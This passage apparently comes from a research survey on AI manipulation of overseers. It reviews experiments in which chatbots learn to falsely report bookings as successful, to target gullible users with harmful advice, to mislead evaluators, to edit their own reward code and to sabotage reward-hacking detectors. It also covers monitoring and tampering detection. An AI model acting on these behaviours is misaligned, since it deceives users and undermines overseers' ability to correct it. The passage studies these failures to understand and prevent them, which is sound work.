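Suppose that further conversation is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the user, that stopping is worth 0, and that she knows which applies. If the chatbot leaves her alone and obeys, she continues when the conversation is good for her and stops when it isn't, so her expected gain is

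$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Now suppose the chatbot manipulates her into always asking for the opposite of what would be good for her, and then does the opposite of what she asks. Her expected gain is still $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so an agent that cares only about her outcomes has no reason to prefer the honest policy. It would prefer to manipulate her if doing so improved those outcomes even slightly, perhaps because it could read her distorted requests more reliably than her ordinary ones.

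Carey and Everitt exclude this policy with a standard that they call shutdown instructability. Let $H=0$ mean that she asks the system to stop, $S=0$ that it has stopped, and $U$ how well things go for her. The system must be obedient, and it must ensure that she is vigilant:

$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid I] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid I] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ means that we set her request to "stop" regardless of what she would have said, and $I$ is the information she has. Vigilance means that she asks the system to stop whenever her information makes stopping the better option. The system must also be cautious, meaning that stopping it never leaves her worse off in expectation than a neutral baseline. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The chatbot that distorts and then reverses requests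 is not obedient, because it keeps talking when she says stop.

The idea of vigilance applies quite well to the supplier case if we treat turning Birch down as the request to stop. The overseer had both prices and knew her own priorities, so her information favoured turning Birch down, but she didn't. A colleague who knew her priorities could establish this without knowing the assistant's motives. Carey and Everitt consider this an advantage, because a definition based on behaviour is easier to test than one based on intent. But they point out that their standard permits some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as letting it continue was still worthwhile for them overall.

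### The disclosure test

A simpler test is whether the influencer would be willing to tell the other person what it is doing. Anthropic uses a version of this test in the constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to behave. Under the constitution, it is a red flag for manipulation if Claude is influencing someone "in ways that Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing" or expects that the person would be upset to learn about the influence. When Anthropic announced the constitution in January 2026, it called the document the final authority on how Claude should behave and said that any other training should be consistent with it.

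The part about upset relies on predicting what the overseer would approve of if she were informed, as Christiano's argument does. An assistant trained on her actual ratings could correctly predict that she would be furious about the Birch report and write it anyway. For the constitution's approach to work, training must therefore make the model act on this prediction as well as make it.

Anthropic calls the test a heuristic and says that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can get ethically complicated. The test can raise false alarms. For example, an assistant helping to bring someone to her own surprise party wouldn't want to reveal the plan, although she would probably be delighted to learn of it afterwards. The test can also miss real problems, because an agent that sees nothing wrong with its influence will willingly disclose it. Dai's honest assistant, for instance,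 passes easily because it tells its user exactly what it is doing.

Anthropic gives more specific rules elsewhere in the constitution. Claude should never create false impressions, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements. This rules out the Birch report. Claude may appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which seems to allow the story of the idle factory. The disclosure test is less clear about the story, because the assistant may be unable to predict whether the overseer would mind.

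OpenAI has comparable rules in its Model Spec, a public set of guidelines for its models. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* reproduces the default behaviours from the first version, which included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would rule out the Birch report, the idle factory and any course that changed what Armstrong's billionaire thought about charity. It would also stop a model from correcting a plain mistake. The February 2025 update is narrower. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, it forbids a model to pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, or to steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. An overseer could check a report for omissions, but she would find none in the Birch report. To find a secret agenda, she would need to know what the assistant was trying to achieve.

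### What the agent and the overseer would have to know

The table lists what someone must know to apply each definition of manipulation, and who knows it when the overseer hasn't noticed the manipulation. It assumes that the agent plans its influence deliberately.

| Account | What must be known | Does the agent know it? | Does the overseer know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether she is aware of the influence, or easily could be | Yes, if it can predict her attention | No |
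| Subverted reason | Whether the influence makes her respond less well to her reasons | As far as it knows her reasons | Rarely |
| Trickery, by the influencer's norms | Whether the influencer thinks the belief, desire or emotion faulty | Yes | No |
| Trickery, by objective norms | Whether the belief, desire or emotion really is faulty | As far as its own judgement is sound | Only if she finds the fault |
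| Carelessness | Whether the influencer cares if she sees good reasons | Yes | No |
| Incentive | Whether influencing her raises the reward in training | Not necessarily | Perhaps, if she knows how developers trained it |
| Intent | Whether the influencer acted for the sake of the effect on her | Yes | No |
| Harm | How she would have fared otherwise, and which result is worse | In part | In part, and often late |
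| Vigilance | Whether she refuses whenever her information favours refusing | Often | Not at the time, though an auditor might |
| Disclosure | Whether the influencer would tell her, and how she would react | Yes, though it has to predict her reaction | No, since she doesn't know there is anything to tell |

The assistant that wrote the Birch report knows enough to judge the report manipulative under nearly every row of the table. It knows that the reader won't notice the order, that she will reach a conclusion it thinks is wrong, and that it wouldn't want to explain why Alder's price comes so late. She knows only what the report contains and what she wanted from a supplier. An auditor who knew only this could show that she picked the worse supplier, and might even show that she would have picked Alder if the report had been ordered differently. But the auditor would find the same things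 if the assistant had followed an innocent template.

The assistant can also apply most of these accounts to the story of the idle factory, but the results differ. The story isn't trickery by the assistant's own norms. The assistant was careless if it chose the story only because vivid stories work, but not if it chose it because a stopped factory is a real risk for this manufacturer. To apply the objective version of trickery, the assistant has to know how much reliability is really worth to her. Developers who wanted an agent to apply one definition of manipulation would have to choose which, and in cases like this their choice would determine whether the agent's influence counts as manipulation.

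Even where the table's entry is "yes", the agent has to represent its own aim in a form it can use. Systems trained by trial and error often have no explicit model of the world, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may divide the world into concepts quite unlike ours. Such a system might influence a mind through planning that doesn't look like planning to do so. If an assistant had arrived at the Birch report by trial and error, Klenk's would be the only account concerning the influencer that clearly applied, and developers would be better placed than the assistant to apply it.

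Kenton and colleagues point out that asking an agent what it is trying to do isn't enough, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer. Testers could instead vary the circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, they could give the assistant many copies of the same task, with the easier delivery targets sometimes in Birch's contract and sometimes in Alder's. If it kept opening with whichever supplier had the easier targets, they would have good evidence of its aim without looking inside it.

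This test works only if the testers think to vary the delivery targets and the assistant doesn't recognise the test. An overseer who suspects nothing has no reason to run it. To check the aim behind an ordinary report, she would need to read that aim from the assistant's internal workings. Carroll and colleagues consider this a promising research direction but not an established method.

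## Experiments in which feedback failed to catch manipulation

Developers commonly train language models on ratings from overseers who can't see what the models are trying to achieve. If these overseers regularly miss manipulation, the theory of the noticing rule predicts that training will reinforce it. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction on simulated users and paid evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported how real users rated their chatbots.

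### Ratings from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that initially behaved well in almost all of their tests. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies in a batch of conversations. The training algorithm then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the best-rated ones and less likely to give replies like the worst-rated ones. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

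The researchers used four settings: therapy-like conversations with users who wanted to do something harmful, advice to users who were unsure about a risky step, political questions, and bookings. They chose these settings because they expected problems in them, so the results show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it would.

The booking setting is the clearest case of feedback missing manipulation. A user asks for a flight or a table, the chatbot calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if it hadn't tried yet, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Like the user here, the rater in Lang and colleagues' CUDA example couldn't see the error, and so couldn't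 tell from the log that an installation had failed.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. It also appeared when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and political settings, the algorithm scored a single reply, so the chatbot gained nothing by influencing later ratings. It still manipulated users, because a reply could influence the rating they gave after reading it. Longer conversations might make the harm worse, but in tests with up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly.

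### A gullible minority

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Each conversation came with a short user profile. Some profiles implied that the user was gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded such encouragement. The other profiles implied that the user was independent, and these users rewarded sound advice.

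When only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour and to advise everyone else properly. It did so even when the profiles didn't describe anyone as gullible, as long as it had some way to tell the groups apart.

A little arithmetic shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that encouragement raises a gullible user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$. A chatbot that treats everybody alike gains from encouragement only if

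$$0.02\,g > 0.98\,l, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g > 49\,l.$$

A chatbot that can recognise the gullible users and encourage only them gains $0.02\,g$ on average, which is positive however small the group is. Encouraging users would bring no gain if the chatbot couldn't predict who will object. Similarly, a learner that could predict the overseer's lapses gained by adopting the noticing rule.

The gullible users could read every word the chatbot wrote to them, but they didn't know that it gave the opposite advice to people who were harder to persuade. Most people would probably be angry to learn that their therapist did this, so the chatbot's encouragement fits the definition of unnoticed manipulation.

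Developers could also miss the manipulation. The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on gullible users often showed no change in their scores. The chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the original model.

### Adding safety data or a judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce it, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The chatbots did score better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which made them look safer than they were.

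The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale. In another version, the algorithm used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The judge often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

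In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false successes. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to recognise this as harmful, so its effect was much like that of a more attentive overseer who still has blind spots.

In the therapy and political settings, by contrast, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the judge had let through. This was a failure of generalisation, because the chatbot behaved more harmfully than in any conversation the judge had approved.

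### How the chatbot justified itself

Williams and colleagues trained one chatbot with users, 10% of whom were gullible, and then let it reason privately before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and often planned to manipulate or deceive people for their supposed benefit. When the researchers confronted it, it tended to either end the conversation or admit that it tailored its answers.

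If this reasoning was sincere, the chatbot wasn't using trickery by Noggle's 1996 definition, because it didn't think it was giving the user a faulty belief. Christiano's questioning test would also work poorly on it, since it could tell a user that it was trying to help. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and the researchers avoid inferring an intention from that reasoning.

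The experiment is also a limited test of Christiano's argument. The original model had been trained to avoid harm in general, and training on the ratings quickly overrode that. Nobody had first trained the model to predict what a fully informed user would think of its plans and to choose accordingly. The results show that bad feedback can override ordinary safety training, but they don't show whether it would also override a standard of the kind Christiano describes.

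### Paid evaluators

The simulated users rewarded what their designers had told them to reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested their models on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017.

In one task, a model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems. The researchers trained the models with automated rewards meant to approximate human judgment. For the stories, one reward model was fitted to people's evaluations of similar arguments and another to general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few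 simple tests.

Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers about the stories, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

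| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

A false approval means an evaluator accepted a wrong answer. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' actual accuracy barely improved.

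The evaluators used their full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its answers about stories, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the evaluator missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but immediately caught the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3%. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

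Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, which would score 50%, although a similar method had scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. This is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to detect an agent's aims from its internal activity, but the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone. The study measured whether people accepted wrong answers and did not establish why the model gave them.

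### A second look at the code

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on much of this. They reviewed the published code and reran one of the three experiments, the one on stories with the general reward. Carroll had co-led the study with simulated users, and all three researchers don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

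They found that the code had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. The model being trained usually couldn't know the right answer, and its reward didn't depend on whether its answer was right, so it could improve its score only by sounding plausible. In the reruns with the original set-up, it chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

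Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. With the story available, the model could earn a higher reward by being right.

They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs doesn't support this. When they kept the new model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so changing the model or having it reason first must have mattered too. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so they can't say whether wrong answers from their retrained model would have convinced more people.

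The original team defends the design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the story is a realistic overseer. They add that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The point about overseers is fair, since they often can't check an answer. But it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being trained, which creates a different problem because the model then can't find the answer. The team had also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text.

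The story experiments are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They show that a model can become more convincing when neither it nor its judge has access to the truth, but not that it would choose persuasion when it could get a good rating honestly.

More of the programming result seems to hold up against the criticism. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. But nobody in this exchange reran the programming experiment, and it involved only ten students. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained, and the p-value was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

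### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

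A great many real people gave the ratings. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published a comparison showing how the model would have behaved without the new reward.

Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The user trial relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward used in training, so it was likely to miss the same faults.

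OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI also used a training signal that opposed it. The episode therefore comes closer than either experiment to testing what happens when bad feedback competes with a written standard. The old signal had apparently limited sycophancy until the balance shifted, which suggests that the outcome depends on how much weight developers give each source of feedback. This also counts against the idea that training on user ratings always produces a sycophantic model.

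Sycophancy is sometimes obvious, and in this case it was noticed quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and began to withdraw the update on Monday. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A subtler change that pleased users for months would have been harder to catch this way.

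### Ratings of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked for subtler effects in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. The researchers used a language model to find conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. Examples include conversations in which Claude confirmed that a user was the victim of a conspiracy, declared a user's partner toxic, or wrote a user's messages to a lover word for word.

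Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include about 76,000 such cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate collection of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, for all three kinds of harm. A model trained on those ratings without any correction would therefore have some incentive to produce more of these conversations.

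The researchers analyzed the ratings but didn't train a model on them to see what it would learn, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. It is also unclear whether Claude was manipulating anyone. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts, and the researchers say the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but on invented prompts it sometimes preferred the reply with more disempowerment potential. A model meant to judge more than immediate user approval can therefore miss some of the same problems that users miss.

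Users' later messages in the same conversations partly show what they had noticed. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, and most of them kept those beliefs. A user who still believes in a conspiracy has no reason to rate the conversation poorly, though one who regrets sending a message might go back and do so.

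The researchers found no cases in which a conversation had demonstrably distorted a user's values. This isn't very reassuring, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the conversation. A purchasing overseer whose priorities had shifted after the story of the idle factory would probably never do so, and would look like a satisfied user in the data.

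### Overseers who get tired

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the overseer's ability to notice things, which has so far been treated as fixed. An agent produces plans, reasoning and requests for permission faster than a person can review them. After approving many in a row, she starts to skim and approves plans because they are fluent or the agent seems confident. If developers count her approvals as successes and train on them, the agent learns to write confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries make careful review less likely, which further worsens her feedback.

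The invented example of 1,000 ratings gives a rough idea of what fatigue could do. If tiredness meant that the overseer caught only 60 of the 100 manipulations instead of 80, the corrections to the manipulation rule would cost

$$1000\,H(0.04) \approx 242 \text{ bits},$$

up from 141, so her ratings would favour the noticing rule considerably more strongly. Unlike random inattention, tiredness is also fairly predictable. An agent that knew how many requests she had already approved that day could make a good guess at how closely she would read the next one.

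Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a potential one and present no new data on it. They argue for it from studies of its separate parts, including research on how automation erodes vigilance, reports that developers approve coding agents' requests without much attention, and Sharma and colleagues' work on users' ratings. Those sources make it plausible that tired people give worse feedback, but they don't show that a deployed agent has learned from such feedback to tire its overseers further or to take advantage of their fatigue. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators worked as hard as before and still accepted more wrong programs, which suggests that feedback can fail without fatigue.

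Mitchell and colleagues propose measurements that could test parts of the loop. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many its overseers catch as the day goes on. It could also track whether the agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as the overseers show more signs of fatigue.

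## Experiments on whether honesty learned from checked cases carries over to unchecked ones

An overseer's feedback is usually more reliable on some tasks than on others. A purchasing manager can check a one-page comparison of two suppliers line by line, but she has to take much of a two-hundred-page report on trust. Suppose developers train an assistant only on one-page comparisons, where she catches every manipulation. Her ratings then fit both a rule against all manipulation and a rule against only the manipulation she notices, so developers can't tell from the ratings which rule the assistant learned. The difference would appear only when the assistant wrote the long report, which she can't fully check.

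Several research groups have run experiments with roughly this structure. Most studied factual answers, computer code or obedience to restrictions, and few studied influence over people.

### What the test needs

The experimenters need cases where they know the truth and the overseer doesn't, and they must keep that truth out of training. If they judged the assistant only by the overseer's ratings, an assistant that exploited her blind spots would get a perfect score. If the truth leaked into training, the experiment would show only that accurate feedback works.

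*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) divides its data into a trusted set and an untrusted set, which correspond to checked and unchecked cases. The overseer's measurements always match the truth in the trusted set, but sometimes don't in the untrusted set, and the overseer can't tell when. The researchers know the truth about both sets but use it only to score the results and to train a comparison model that shows the best performance a method could reach.

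Their way of scoring carries over easily to manipulation. Pick at random an honest report $h$ and a manipulative report $m$, both of which the overseer would rate highly, and ask how often the learned standard $\hat{R}$ prefers the honest one:

$$A = P\big(\hat{R}(h) > \hat{R}(m)\big).$$

A standard that follows the manipulation rule scores near 1. One that follows the noticing rule favours neither report, so it scores about 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the standard favours the manipulative reports.

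It also matters whether the overseer has rated the unchecked cases wrongly or hasn't rated them at all. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two ways a model can outdo a poor supervisor. It can correct errors in the supervisor's labels, or it can extend what it has learned to cases the labels don't cover. Correction is harder because training keeps pushing the model to reproduce the wrong labels. An assistant that has seen 20 missed manipulations rated highly would have to correct those ratings, while one trained only on the one-page reports would have to extend what it learned from them.

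### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested correction at OpenAI by letting a small language model stand in for the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

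$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when they were only a little stronger than their supervisors, but close to nothing under the weakest supervisors. Results were worst in reward modelling, in which the student learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students there usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

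In this experiment, giving the right answer corresponds to the manipulation rule, and giving the supervisor's answer corresponds to the noticing rule. The language results lean towards the manipulation rule, but the students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues could tell because the students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must give the same wrong answer as the supervisor on at least 20% of the questions, which is half of the supervisor's errors.

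With longer training, the student copied more of its supervisor's errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues note that unlimited training data should lead to perfect imitation, just as more ratings favour the noticing rule in the invented example of 1,000 actions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived limits on how well a student can perform. It attributes them mainly to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and recommends against training for too long on weak labels.

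One finding is more encouraging for proponents of approval-direction. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn those errors. In the invented example, a more capable learner instead gained more from the noticing rule.

The researchers caution that copying the supervisor may be an easier failure to avoid in their experiment than with human overseers. A large model has had little practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, but it has read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting people's mistakes. In further tests with artificial errors, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

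Burns and colleagues also tried a training method that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but the method didn't help on every task. It might help an assistant that already has a good concept of manipulation keep that concept despite a few misleading ratings, but it would also make an assistant with a bad concept more confident in it.

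The reward-modelling result is the closest of the three to approval, but its "correct" labels were ordinary human preferences from the data used to train ChatGPT. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned what human raters actually approved of, with their oversights included, so even complete success would not have shown that a model can learn informed approval.

### Detecting tampered measurements

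Roger and colleagues come closer to the problem, because their unchecked cases include deliberate attempts to fool the overseer. One of their datasets turns the vault and diamond from *Eliciting latent knowledge* into short computer programs. In each program, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector's code and a robber's code then act on the list. The program then measures the shine of the shiniest item, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the printed contents mention a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has already overwritten the readings for shine and printed contents, so all three measurements are what they would be if the diamond were there.

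The training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and a tenth of the untrusted ones were successful fakes of this sort. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn it into a detector that could tell a real diamond from a faked one, without giving it the true answers for the untrusted programs.

The simplest method is to train the detector on trusted cases and hope that it learns to detect whether the diamond is there, not whether the measurements look right. On the diamond programs, four elaborate methods beat the simple ones. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling. They fell well short according to its discussion of the results, but almost matched it according to its summary of the datasets.

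Another dataset consists of stories that GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. In some stories the AI earns the money, while in others it forges the bank's website, sends the auditor a carefully written fraudulent email and invents the transaction records. GPT-4 then predicted what the auditor would find when visiting the website, phoning the bank and reading the accounts. A detector trained on true answers could tell real profits from faked ones almost perfectly, so the stories contained the necessary information. No detector trained without those answers did nearly as well. Some that learned only from trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate a faked profit as more likely to be real than a real one.

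That result gives reason to doubt that an aversion learned on easy cases will extend to hard ones on its own. The trusted stories matched the truth perfectly, yet the detectors learned something that scored the hard ones in the wrong direction. They may have learned to recognise how convincing a success would look, in which case an elaborate forgery might well score higher than a modest but genuine profit.

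The most successful method on the stories learned from failed tampering. If the website shows the money but the bank denies it on the telephone, something odd has probably happened, even if nobody knows what. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise such cases, then used it to find tampering that had fooled all three checks. It worked better than the simple methods but was far from perfect. On a third dataset, where the task was to find incorrect programs that passed all their tests, no method made much progress towards the ceiling, and the simple methods did better than the elaborate ones.

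These experiments suggest that ordinary training is more likely to produce the noticing rule, though the better detectors show that a model's internal activity can contain some usable information about the truth. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers created the tampered examples themselves instead of training an AI to tamper. The stories involve deceiving a person, but always by forgery or similar fraud, whereas the Birch report contains no forged fact for a detector to find.

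### From mild gaming to serious gaming

Punishing small offences, which overseers catch easily, might also remove large ones that they don't catch. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this at Anthropic in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattering a user's political views and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A version without this training never did so in 100,000 trials.

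The researchers then trained the model to stop gaming the early tasks. Afterwards, it edited its reward less often but didn't stop. This partial carry-over is some evidence for the manipulation rule. However, the numbers are small, and a model needs no theory of influence to recognise that rewriting a reward calculation is a plain violation.

In November 2025, a larger Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a program can make its tests stop early and report success. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks and trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. After the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it began to misbehave in unrelated ways. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage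 code meant to detect reward hacking.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations. It behaved well in tests with similar conversations but continued to misbehave when it acted as an agent with tools, which the training had not covered. This result counts against the manipulation rule, but it isn't direct evidence for the noticing rule, because the model may simply have learned to behave well in chats without considering what anyone would notice.

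A change to the instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still hacked in over 99% of cases, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The rewards were the same in both versions, so something besides the rewards must have affected what the model learned. It apparently already distinguished acts people would object to from acts they would accept, and rewarding an act it classed as forbidden had a different effect from rewarding the same act when it was permitted.

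In the case of the Birch report, this supports the proponents' view that a pretrained model can represent an objection its overseer never expressed. But if the assistant understands that she would object and she keeps rewarding it anyway, it may become more willing to deceive people in general. The remedy may not remove this problem. The subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), "common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers", raises the possibility that some treated models would still misbehave in circumstances the testers didn't try.

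### Training a model to confess

Christiano proposed questioning an agent about what it was trying to achieve. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI researchers Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to answer a similar question. After each answer, the model wrote a second message reporting whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The reward for this confession depended only on its honesty, and confessing never lowered the reward for the original answer, even when the model admitted to cheating.

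The team tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is encouraging for cases where the model knows what it did and has an instruction to compare it with. If the overseer had told her purchasing assistant not to steer her, a confession might be the easiest way for her to find out that it had put Birch first on purpose.

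But a judge still has to decide during training whether a confession is honest. This is easier than judging the answer because the judge can look for the specific fault the model reported. If the model reports no fault and the judge finds none, the judge will accept the confession as honest, so training will reward the model for leaving out faults the judge can't find. The study's results mostly concern factual and instruction-following failures. They support the manipulation rule to the extent that the model admits faults it could have hidden, but the researchers could count only faults that their tests were built to reveal.

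### Written principles and awareness of being tested

Developers can also give a model the principles themselves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The principles forbade covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that the user would want. On a wide range of tasks unlike those in training, covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

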